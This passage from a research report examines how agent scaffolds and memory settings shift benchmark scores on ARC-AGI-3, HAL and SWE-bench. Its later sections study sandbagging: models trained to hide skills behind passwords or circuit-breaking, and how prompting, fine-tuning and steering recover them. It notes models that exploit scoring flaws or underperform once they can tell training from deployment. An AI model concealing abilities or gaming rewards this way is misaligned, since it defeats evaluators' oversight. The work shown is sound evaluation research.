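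None of these scores is a held-out result. The agent in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) contains no rules for particular games, and most of its development used only ls20, but the paper concludes that only private games can test directly how well the approach generalises. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were released after the public games and may have been trained on them. Hiding a game's name doesn't remove that risk, since a model might recognise the game from how it looks or behaves.

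Subtracting private scores from public ones would not measure overfitting cleanly, because the two sets differ in difficulty and it is unclear which is harder. The launch paper describes the public games as materially easier, while the ARC Prize testing policy in force in November 2026 describes them as harder than the semi-private ones.

The competition is a better test, because its organisers score entries on games that entrants can't see. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. ARC Prize describes an earlier entry by the same team, which won a mid-season prize, as a small open-source model that plays by writing and running Python code, much as in the Duke scaffold. Entrants can train their models as well as build scaffolds, so the score doesn't isolate the scaffold's contribution. But it is strong evidence that preparation on the public games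 is of some use on new ones.

### Two memory settings

The minimal set-up itself had a large effect. Even the leaderboard "without a harness" used a very simple scaffold, as this report defines the term, because something still had to pass the game screens to the model and determine how much of the history to keep.

OpenAI's models reason in private messages before they reply. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private messages after every action, so at each move the model saw its past actions and brief notes but none of the thinking behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest part.

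OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. Instead of deleting old material when a conversation grew too long, it used compaction, in which the model continues from a summary. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI did not report how much each change contributed. It has an obvious interest in higher scores, but it compared the same model on the same games.

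This result also suggests another explanation for the failures described in an earlier analysis. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning records to find out why the two models had scored under 1%. It found that they noticed what an action did without working out the wider rule, mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, and completed levels without understanding why they had won. GPT-5.5 in particular would name the right idea, fail to commit to it, and go back to guessing what kind of game it was playing. ARC Prize attributed these failures to the model, but they are also roughly what one would expect of a player who loses their train of thought after every move. Reading failed runs is usually good practice, but here it did not by itself reveal the cause.

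### Two scores for one model

OpenAI's comparison used public games, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* soon gave results for two scaffolds on semi-private games. The Standard scaffold carries forward only the notes that the model writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
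|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels, but the gap is almost as large at the same effort level. At maximum effort, the run with the adapter also cost less, about $17,000 compared with $26,000 without it. With the adapter, extra reasoning hardly changes the score, perhaps because the model does not have to work out the game again at every move.

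Oddly, in the Standard column, the model did twice as well with no reasoning as with low-effort reasoning. This may be because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the scaffold keeps, while at low effort some of that thinking goes into messages the scaffold discards.

The pattern has continued with newer models. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% in the Standard scaffold, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest Standard score, 81.2%. The choice of scaffold also changes the gap between models. Astra leads Gemini by about 20 points in the Standard scaffold and by 2.5 with adapters, although scores so close to 100% leave little room for a difference.

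ARC Prize decided to publish both results for each model, with labels. The Standard scaffold shows how models compare under one minimal interface, and the Foundation still believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its provider designed for it. Publishing both seems right, because the Foundation has a strong case for using the common interface to compare models but a weaker one for using it to match the human test. The people in its testing centre had no notebooks, but they could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier.

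### A memory repair compared with a playbook

The two memory settings and a game playbook can both add tens of points to the same score, but the added information comes from different sources. Retained reasoning gives the model only what it worked out itself during that game, while a playbook contains what an engineer learned from other games. On a long task of an entirely different kind, such as tracing a fault in a large program, the memory settings would still preserve the model's earlier work, but the playbook would not help.

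OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding product Codex, and had trained its models to work with them, so nobody designed them around ARC's puzzles. They removed an obstacle, in the sense used earlier for retest gains. That obstacle, the loss of memory, is not quite a spurious failure in METR's sense, because it hurts most on long tasks with hidden rules and might go unnoticed on short ones.

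That unevenness helps distinguish a memory repair from a playbook. A memory repair should make little difference to the first few moves and more as a game goes on, while a playbook should help from the first move. PRO-LONG fits the prediction for a memory repair, since its log helped most clearly in games where the current screen doesn't reveal how the game works.

Scaffolds such as Schema are harder to classify. They contain no facts about any game, but their method of writing the rules as a program and planning inside it suits small worlds where the same action always has the same effect. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* leaves open whether the method would work as well in longer or noisier settings. Tests in other settings would be needed to tell whether it is domain-specific overfitting by the Foundation's definition or a good general way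 to investigate an unfamiliar system.

Karten and his co-workers used two Pokémon games to develop the scaffold that played more efficiently in their comparison. It lets the model save routines, store memories and rewrite its own instructions as it plays. They then ran a small test of it on ARC-AGI-3, after making three adjustments that gave the model no information about any particular game. It scored 20.5%, against 8.25% for the other scaffold, which suggests that the approach carried over to a different family of games. But each scaffold played every game only once, and the two had different limits on the number of actions.

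### Scaffolds found by automatic search

Engineers can now use a model to revise a scaffold automatically. The model runs an agent on a set of development tasks, reads the records of the agent's failures, rewrites the prompts or the code, and tries again. The builders keep the version that scores best. This search can test many more versions than a person would, so it has more chances to find one that works only on the development tasks.

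Early results were encouraging. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) introduced a search over agents written as code. Agents it found in another domain beat hand-designed ones by 25.9% and 13.2% on two sets of maths problems, and agents found on maths also did well at reading comprehension. Models of that time seldom reasoned at length without prompting, so a scaffold that made them do so could have helped on almost any task.

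*Meta-Harness* (2026) reports that scaffolds from its search carried over to new text-classification datasets and, in mathematics, to models that were not used in the search. The paper also points out that overfitting is easier to spot in code than in a model's weights, because anyone reading a scaffold can see whether it contains a long list of special cases.

Transfer to another model is weaker evidence of breadth than it may seem, because a scaffold fitted to a test contains information about that test that can help any model using the scaffold. Transfer to other kinds of task is a stricter test of breadth.

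*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested whether one scaffold's gains carried over to new tasks and a new model. Claude Opus 4.8 revised the scaffold, Claude Code, over four rounds while the agent, running the model LongCat-2.0, worked on three system-optimisation tasks. The researchers then froze the scaffold. It helped on other system-optimisation tasks and with a new model, but not on unrelated kinds of task. Brain-training trials tended to find the same pattern of near transfer without far transfer, although four rounds on three tasks is a very small search.

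Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report two other problems with many of these studies in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. Earlier work, including *Meta-Harness*, had searched for harnesses and reported final scores on the same benchmarks. It had also not run the equivalent of an active control, which would check whether using the search's computing power to let the agent try each task several times would have helped as much.

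Wang and colleagues ran it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and allowed up to five rounds or attempts per task. The table shows the average over three models.

| Method | No access to the tests | Access to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Original scaffold, best of five attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Evolved scaffold, one attempt | 67.4% | 69.7% |

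In the left-hand column, the model had to judge its own attempts, and the search made the average scaffold slightly worse. GPT-5.4 dropped from 75.3% to 69.7%. In the right-hand column, the tests guided the search and also picked out a correct attempt if there was one, which is why five attempts did so well. The search reaches only 79.0% even when credited with every task that any of its five successive scaffolds solved. The reusable improvement, measured as the difference between one attempt with the old scaffold and one with the new, is about 2 points. Wang and colleagues also report that evolved scaffolds generalised only to a limited extent when the search tasks were separate from the final ones.

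Their results on games were much better. On ARC-AGI-3, revising the scaffold separately for each game beat repeated refinement with a fixed scaffold by 80% in relative terms, for the same budget. The agent adapts its scaffold to the game it is playing, so this gain is closer to learning during a task than to transfer from one game to another. The method may work there because the games are unfamiliar and long, and give a lot of feedback.

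An early 8-point gain on held-out tasks and a later 37-point gain on private games are therefore compatible. The largest gains came from giving models back information they had already produced, while searching for better instructions on a particular set of tasks produced smaller, less reliable gains. Both patterns have exceptions. Few of the studies froze a scaffold and measured its gain on both the development tasks and several unrelated kinds of task.

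### Scaffold ideas that move into models

The Foundation expects the best general scaffold ideas to move from independent research into model developers' own scaffolds, and then into the models themselves. Its example is chain-of-thought, which began as a technique that outside researchers used to prompt GPT-3. OpenAI then developed it internally and released it in 2024 as part of o1, a model that reasons before answering without being told to.

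*Continual-ARC* (2026) tested that last step on a small scale. The researchers gave agents a long stream of puzzles from an earlier ARC test and let them store programs and notes. They then tested a Qwen model on 100 held-out puzzles made from the same building blocks. Before training, Qwen solved 31 in a simple loop without memory but only 18 in the richer scaffold, which it struggled to operate. Expert guidance in the scaffold raised its results to between 22 and 33, roughly making up the loss. A stronger model had solved 98% of the puzzles in the stream, but its notes and programs did not measurably help Qwen on the held-out ones. After the researchers trained Qwen's weights to imitate an expert, it solved between 47 and 52. They conclude that it had learned both to use the scaffold and something about the puzzles.

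ARC-AGI-3 may have followed a similar course. In the spring of 2026 models needed an elaborate scaffold to make much progress, but by December Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in the Standard scaffold. Developers may have trained their models to do what the scaffolds used to do, but the models have also become stronger in general, and some may have trained on similar games. The Foundation suspects that models trained on tasks similar to those in its earlier tests. While solving a puzzle from one of those tests, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's colour code, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although the prompt had not mentioned it. Keeping the test tasks secret from a scaffold's builders doesn't prevent a model from training on thousands of similar tasks.

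## What leaderboard records show about scaffolds and models

Controlled experiments are expensive, so most of them cover only a few models and scaffolds. Public leaderboards hold many more results, from scaffolds that people use in practice. But nobody designed these records to separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, and estimates of each contribution vary widely with the method of analysis.

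### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes HAL, a leaderboard built because like-for-like comparisons were rare. Only two of its nine benchmarks had earlier results for four or more of its nine models in the same scaffold. Running the models on the benchmarks took 21,730 attempts at tasks and cost about $40,000.

For nearly every benchmark, the leaderboard used a scaffold that other researchers had built for that benchmark. CORE-Agent, for example, has prompts written for CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent has to reproduce the results of published research. On three benchmarks, the leaderboard also ran a generalist scaffold, which keeps the same prompts and tools across benchmarks. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a small set of software repair tasks, but the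 generalist cost less in 20 of those 24 comparisons.

Kapoor and his co-workers also report a ninefold difference in cost between two web-browsing agents of nearly equal accuracy. One was GPT-5 in a scaffold called SeeAct and the other was Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse. Because the models differed too, we don't know how much of the difference came from the scaffold. On a customer-service test, they had to discard a scaffold because its worked examples included some of the test's tasks, which they discovered only after paying for the runs.

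HAL's team writes in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that they had just published results for Claude Opus 4.5 when the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that a scaffold using Claude Code did far better. The table combines HAL's result pages for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code*.

| Scaffold for Claude Opus 4.5 | Tasks solved, out of 45 | Accuracy | Cost |
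|---|---|---|---|
| HAL generalist | 15 | 33.3% | $127 |
| CORE-Agent | 19 | 42.2% | $169 |
| Claude Code | 35 | 77.8% | $87 |

The four-task gap between the first two scaffolds could easily be luck, but the 16-task gap between the last two is too large to be luck. According to HAL's page on *CORE-Bench Hard*, the lead was even clearer after the team corrected a few grading errors by hand, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

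Anyone who tested the model only with CORE-Agent, the scaffold made for CORE-Bench, would have concluded that it could do fewer than half of the tasks. Claude Code is a general coding product, so its lead probably doesn't come mainly from preparation for CORE-Bench. The lead may come partly from a good match between model and scaffold, since Anthropic makes both. The model matters too, because the older Claude Opus 4.1 solved only 42% of the tasks in Claude Code.

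### A regression on HAL's results

In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) directed Claude Opus in analysing HAL's results for 18 models. For each scaffold, they plotted the best accuracy available at each price. In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of the generalist one at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that progress in algorithms cuts the price of a given performance about tenfold a year, so switching to the specialised scaffold in those cases would be worth about two years of such progress.

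That comparison needs some caution because each curve takes the best results from any model, so the cheap and expensive points at a given accuracy may come from different models. HAL's costs also leave out the discount for recently processed text, which overstates the cost of scaffolds that resend long conversations.

The researchers then asked whether models or scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance. They worked in four steps:

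1. They converted each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). This stretches the ends of the scale, so that a rise from 94% to 95% counts nearly five times as much as one from 50% to 51%.
2. They fitted a baseline regression, which predicted the logit from the logarithm of the price and a separate constant for each benchmark. Its adjusted R² was 0.519, meaning that price and benchmark accounted for about 52% of the variance, after a penalty for the number of terms.
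3. They added a constant for each model and noted how far the adjusted R² rose.
4. They went back to the baseline, added a constant for each scaffold instead, and noted the rise again.

The scaffold constants raised the figure more than the model constants did. Adding both, in either order, gave a similar result.

The benchmark constants are necessary because most of the specialised scaffolds ran on a single benchmark. Without them, the regression would attribute an easy benchmark's high scores to the scaffold. Even with them, the comparison slightly favours scaffolds over models, because a model's constant has to be the same on every benchmark, even if the model is good at coding and poor at browsing, while the constant for a scaffold that ran on one benchmark only has to fit that benchmark.

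Controlling for price also means that the result concerns how much accuracy a user gets for their money, as Gundlach and his co-authors say. Stronger models tend to cost more per token, so the price term has probably absorbed part of the difference between strong and weak models that the model constants would otherwise capture. The result therefore does not show that scaffolds matter more than models for what an agent can do when money is no constraint, which is closer to the question in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

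### Gaps on other leaderboards

Zhang and colleagues collected cases in which one model's score rose after a change of scaffold alone.

| Benchmark | Model | Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | From SEAL, a standard scaffold, to Claude Code | 45.9% | 55.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | From SWE-agent to the scaffold of xAI, Grok's developer | 58.6% | 72–75% |
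| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-5.4 | Automatic revision of the scaffold | 69.7% | 77.0% |
| Vercel's own agent tasks | Not named | From 15 tools to 2 | 80% | 100% |

Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* adds gaps of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified.

Zhang's team point out that the six leading models on SWE-bench Pro differ by only 4.9 points when all use SEAL, about half of what Opus gained from Claude Code. But leading models have similar scores almost by definition, and including weaker ones would widen the range. The SWE-bench Pro figures come from Morph, which sells tools for coding agents and so benefits if people believe scaffolds matter.

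In the first two rows, the better scaffold came from the model's own developer. A developer knows its model well, can train it to work in that scaffold, and has a reason to publish a high score. The gain may be real for anyone who uses the same product, but the scores alone don't show how much of it would carry over to other tasks.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examines the whole public SWE-bench leaderboard. Among models that appear with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores is 15.6 points. Among scaffolds that appear with at least two models, the median gap between a scaffold's best and worst scores is 12.0 points. According to the paper, these gaps are not causal effects, because some teams put in more effort and some fitted their scaffold to one model.

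Even a scaffold's name doesn't reliably identify what ran. Five pairings of model and scaffold appear on that leaderboard more than once, and scores for the same pairing differ by a median of 5.4 points. One team's three entries with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 39.6%, 55.4% and 62.8%, presumably because the team kept improving the scaffold. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it significantly upgraded its own scaffold in February 2026, so a rise in scores across that date reflects both better models and a better scaffold.

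### Whether rankings survive

If a scaffold added ten points to every model's score, the ranking would stay the same, and researchers who only want to know which model is better could ignore the scaffold. Gundlach and his co-authors used Kendall's τ to test whether scaffolds preserve rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The chance that a random pair of models keeps its order is (τ + 1) / 2.

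On SciCode, a scientific programming test, models mostly kept their ranking when the scaffold changed. On GAIA, τ was only 0.17, so a pair of models kept its order 58% of the time, little better than the 50% expected by chance. On CORE-Bench Hard, the rankings in CORE-Agent and Claude Code were negatively related, but HAL lists only four models in Claude Code, so the comparison rests on only six pairs. Small samples are a common problem in these comparisons. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last of three models in another, but the test had only 15 tasks, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points.

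*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) seems to contradict this, since it finds that rankings are stable but absolute scores are not. Ndzomga wanted to save money by running agents on only some of a benchmark's tasks, so he used results from eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds to test whether a subset could predict the full results. The test included agents whose scaffolds had not been used to choose the subset.

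For those agents, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.92, and about 90% of pairs were in the right order. Predictions of the scores themselves were much worse, with an R² of 0.65, compared with 0.90 when the data could include other agents with the same scaffold. These figures use the method of choosing tasks that worked best on each benchmark. Averaged over all the methods he tried, the correlation was 0.87 and the R² was 0.50.

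The two findings are compatible because they concern different changes. Ndzomga changed the tasks and ranked whole agents, each a fixed pairing of model and scaffold, while Gundlach's team changed the scaffold and kept the tasks the same. A short test can reliably show that one agent beats another without showing that the winner's model would still win in a different scaffold.

*Agent psychometrics* (2026) provides stronger support for stable model rankings. It splits each agent's estimated ability on Terminal-Bench 2.0 into a model part and a scaffold part. The model parts correlated at 0.974 with the same models' abilities when all used one common scaffold. But models had results in only three scaffolds on average, including the common one, so the two sets of estimates share much of their data.

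A correct ranking is not enough for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a safety threshold is an absolute level and the strongest of ten models may be far below it or well above it. Ndzomga advises against using his shortcut for absolute claims about capability.

### Papers that omit the set-up

Leaderboards at least tend to name the scaffold. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, used a DeepSeek model to identify 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding, and extract what each reported. They had readable full texts for 4,766 of them.

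About 72% of the full texts described how the researchers prompted the model. Of the texts on models that could reason before answering, 21% stated whether that mode was on. Of those on models that could use tools, under 6% stated whether the model had any. Across all 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2%) gave every setting that applied to their model, although the share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the model under test.

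The models were often old or weak as well. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, the median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of testing. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The size of the lag is uncertain because most papers gave no test date, so the auditors assumed one 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median lag was 3.5 points.

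The audit does not show that any paper's conclusion is wrong, since nobody repeated the tests with a better set-up. To illustrate how much performance might be lost, Gringras and Salahshoor describe a chain of nine downgrades that lowers a SWE-bench Verified score from 80.8% to 9.9%. Six of the steps are estimates, and the three measured ones also switch to an older model, so the chain provides little evidence about the effect of settings alone. Still, a paper reporting that "AI" failed at some dangerous task offers little reassurance if it doesn't state whether the model had tools.

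### Why the scaffold's share can look huge or tiny

People choose a scaffold because they expect it to suit the benchmark or the model, so a good leaderboard score may reflect the scaffold, the match or the effort behind it. More data of the same kind would not fix this basic weakness. HAL also tested most pairings only once. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) checked how much such results depend on which pairings are on record by leaving out one benchmark-scaffold pairing at a time. The scaffold's estimated share of the variance was among the least stable estimates.

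These problems alone do not explain why scaffolds outweigh models in Gundlach's regression but account for only 0.3% of the variance in the controlled experiment by Dan and colleagues. The two analyses also break down different kinds of variance. Dan's team analyzed the variance in individual passes and failures, which comes mostly from task difficulty and luck. Gundlach's regression uses HAL's data, where each result is an average over a whole benchmark. Averaging removes the differences between tasks, and the regression then removes the differences between benchmarks.

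A small experiment by Zhang's team lets readers calculate both kinds of figure from the same results. The team ran three models on 100 software repairs, twice each, in three scaffolds of its own. The minimal scaffold could not retry after an error, the improved one could, and the full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
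| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Zhang's team found that the variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance across models. But the choice of scaffold accounts for only a small share of the variance among individual attempts. The overall success rate is 58%, so the variance of a single pass or fail is 0.58 × 0.42, or about 0.24. The three scaffolds' average success rates are 53.2%, 58.0% and 63.2%, which have a variance of about 0.0017. The scaffold's share is therefore 0.0017 / 0.24, or about 0.7%, even though switching from the worst scaffold to the best raises the average success rate by ten percentage points.

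Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what each study chose to compare. Zhang's team picked three models because they were close together on a leaderboard, and deliberately made one scaffold poor. Dan's team used three scaffolds that all worked well and included one model that was clearly weaker than the others, and found that the model's share was nine times the scaffold's. HAL mostly compares a specialised scaffold with one generalist scaffold. Gundlach's team acknowledge that a different baseline would have given different results, and that many of the same scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline that could not use tools.

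## Experiments on models with a known hidden ability

None of the experiments so far could show how much ability a score missed. If a new scaffold takes a model from 40% to 60%, the best possible scaffold might reach 61% or 95%, and the evaluator has no way to tell which. Researchers can get around this by taking a model whose level of skill they know, training it to hide that skill under ordinary conditions, and measuring how much of it each elicitation method recovers.

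### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do their best only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to answer like a much weaker model. The researchers could use the password to check what the model was able to do, but the elicitation methods had to manage without it. The result is a measure that ordinary evaluations lack:

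share recovered = (score after elicitation − score without the password) / (score with the password − score without it)

If a model scores 20% without the password and 70% with it, a prompt that brings it to 45% has recovered half of the hidden ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing one. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to perform well, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't effectively provide the capability. If the task is to translate French words, telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French-English dictionary is not. A playbook with a complete method for a break-in looks more like the dictionary. The definition leaves out abilities that a little fine-tuning would bring out, which matter if attackers can download the model's weights.

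The hidden skills included programming, mathematics and general knowledge. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and so needs no demonstrations. It often worked, but it failed when the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

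### The Elicitation Game

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering (changing the numbers inside a model while it runs) as elicitation methods on multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Some models had an ordinary password lock. Others were also trained with circuit-breaking, which disrupts their internal processing when the password is missing and makes the skill harder to recover.

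On the multiple-choice questions, prompting and fine-tuning both recovered the hidden ability, but steering did not. On the programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the more robust models. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) note in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that Hofstätter's team recommended fine-tuning because of these results.

The team released its models, and Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) retested four of them in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. All four were versions of Mistral, a small open model. The "base" versions started from a raw text predictor and the "instruct" versions from a model trained to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of questions each version answered correctly. Each question had four options, so guessing would score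 about 25%.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the model's reply for it | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |

The third column shows how much a score can depend on the prompt. An evaluator who gave that model five worked examples would have concluded that it was guessing, although another simple technique more than doubled the score. Neither prompt helped the circuit-broken instruct model, so prompting may not work for every prompt and model as it did in the original experiment.

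Fine-tuning did surprisingly badly on the password-locked models, and its results varied widely between repeats. Niyigaba and colleagues used a few demonstrations drawn from a general-knowledge test, so their result is stronger evidence against careless fine-tuning than against fine-tuning on good examples of the task itself.

The conclusion that steering does not work has not held up either. Le and colleagues compared a model's internal activity when it was and wasn't concealing a skill and found a direction that separated the two states. They then set the activity along that direction to its value when the model wasn't concealing the skill. Earlier steering pushed activity in a chosen direction without setting it to a particular value. Across eleven password-locked models of their own, the new method recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, about as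 much as fine-tuning. On the models from *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 99% and 94% with the two password-locked Mistral versions, and 44% with a Google Gemma model. The 2025 experiment had therefore shown only that one form of steering failed.

Circuit-breaking was much harder to undo. On a circuit-broken model that Le's team built, the new steering recovered nothing and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. The ability was still there, because the same model scored within 4 percentage points of its original level when given the password. On Hofstätter's circuit-broken model, steering recovered 35% when the model wrote freely and the researchers counted only coherent answers. Much of the text it wrote was incoherent. Recovery had seemed to be 89% when they looked only at which answer letter the model favoured.

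### Why a failed attempt proves little

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of researchers had to identify which of five models were concealing abilities, or "sandbagging", without knowing how another team had trained them. The investigators first tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, some of them irrelevant, such as Bible verses. One sandbagging model, code-named Cedar, improved less under these prompts than some ordinary models. After prompting the models, reading their answers and checking their internal activity, the investigators classified only one of the five correctly.

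They then fine-tuned each model on a single correct demonstration of the task. Cedar rose above even the level it reached with its password.

An evaluator who had tried seventeen prompts on Cedar and seen little change could easily have reported that the ability was absent. The same caution should apply when a scaffold fails to raise a score. These experiments mostly tested prompts rather than elaborate scaffolds, but neither changes the weights that produce the concealment. A failed attempt is better evidence that an ability is absent if the same method has worked on comparable models with a known hidden ability, though Le's results show that success depends heavily on the type of concealment.

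### Whether fine-tuning revealed the skill or taught it

Fine-tuning recovers more of the hidden ability than prompting does in many of these experiments, but it can also give a model a skill it didn't have. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced on its own.

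Taylor's team found two likely cases. In one, models played noughts and crosses against a program that always played the same way. After training on one winning game, most models won nearly every time because they could repeat the winning moves. The other involved Oak, a model that concealed part of its ability at hacking puzzles. Its password raised its score by 13 percentage points, but training on one demonstration raised it by about 35. By the formula above, the training recovered 270% of what was hidden. The extra 22 points may be new skill, or they may come from fixing an ordinary weakness that the password left in place. The password score is therefore the best performance the researchers had seen rather than a true ceiling.

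Outside such experiments there is no password score, so evaluators need other signs of whether a model already had a skill. One is how much training the improvement took. If a model already has a skill, an example only has to show which skill to use. For instance, a model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and one example can be enough to show which kind of answer the evaluator wants.

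Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a measurement. Just before the model learns from each training example, the researcher notes the probability p that it gives to the correct answer. The cost of that answer in bits is −log₂ p, so a probability of 1/4 costs 2 bits and a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit. The measure adds up how much worse the model was during training than at the end:

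excess description length = sum over training examples of (cost of that answer − finished model's average cost on new questions)

Two hypothetical models both start by guessing among four options, at 2 bits per answer, and finish at 0.2 bits. The first drops to 0.2 after one example, so its total excess over that final level is 1.8 bits, however many examples follow. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples and averages 1.1 bits per answer, which is 0.9 above its final level, so its total is 900 bits. Their scores before and after are identical, but the second model took in 500 times as much information from the examples, so the first was probably using a skill it already had.

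The pace of learning is a second sign. Donoway and colleagues expect the information gained per example to fall from the beginning when training reveals a skill. The gain may rise first when training teaches a skill with several parts, because the model can't do the whole task until it has met every part. They report that models taught multiplication in advance needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information to learn a related task. *Bits That Count* similarly finds that a few bits, often from a single example, can unlock much of a model's best performance when the skill already exists. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights, which have little room for new knowledge, can close up to half of the performance gap.

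These signs can mislead. A model learning to write "The answer is X" will improve quickly whether or not it has the underlying skill, so Donoway's team advise scoring only the answer. The number of examples is also a poor measure of how much information they contain. Greenblatt's multiple-choice models needed hundreds of demonstrations to recover knowledge they certainly had, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a whole program. By contrast, one example was enough to teach a winning sequence in noughts and crosses, because there was so little to learn.

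### Gains on untrained tasks

When the amount of training leaves it unclear whether a model already had an ability, transfer to other tasks helps to decide. Training Cedar to win at noughts and crosses did not improve its scores on other tests, as one would expect if it had memorised a sequence of moves. But after training on one science question, Cedar gained 17 percentage points on hacking puzzles. A single worked science answer can hardly have taught it to hack, so the training must have unlocked an ability it already had. In Greenblatt's experiments, too, training on one category of mathematics unlocked the other categories, and training on either programming or mathematics unlocked the other.

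A lack of transfer is harder to interpret. Oak concealed its ability only on the hacking puzzles, and training it on other tasks did not bring that ability back. An evaluator might have concluded that Oak's later gain from a hacking demonstration was entirely newly learned, although Oak had at least some of the skill from the start.

Transfer also doesn't show that a model was concealing anything. An ordinary Llama model gained 10 points on a reasoning test after training on one programming example, the same gain as from training on the reasoning test itself. This is one reason Taylor's investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly when they were allowed to use training. Evaluators who want to know what a model can do don't necessarily have to determine whether it was concealing an ability, because they can count a revealed ability without knowing why it was missing.

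### How far trained concealment resembles the real thing

Fine-tuning works best when someone can supply good demonstrations, which may be impossible for abilities beyond those of the people running the test. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tested whether weaker supervisors could still recover hidden skills in mathematics, science and programming. They reliably could when the researchers combined demonstrations with reinforcement learning. Neither method was reliable alone, according to a summary from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations usually led the models to exploit flaws in the scoring. The combination failed if a model could tell training from deployment, because it could then perform well in training and underperform again afterwards.

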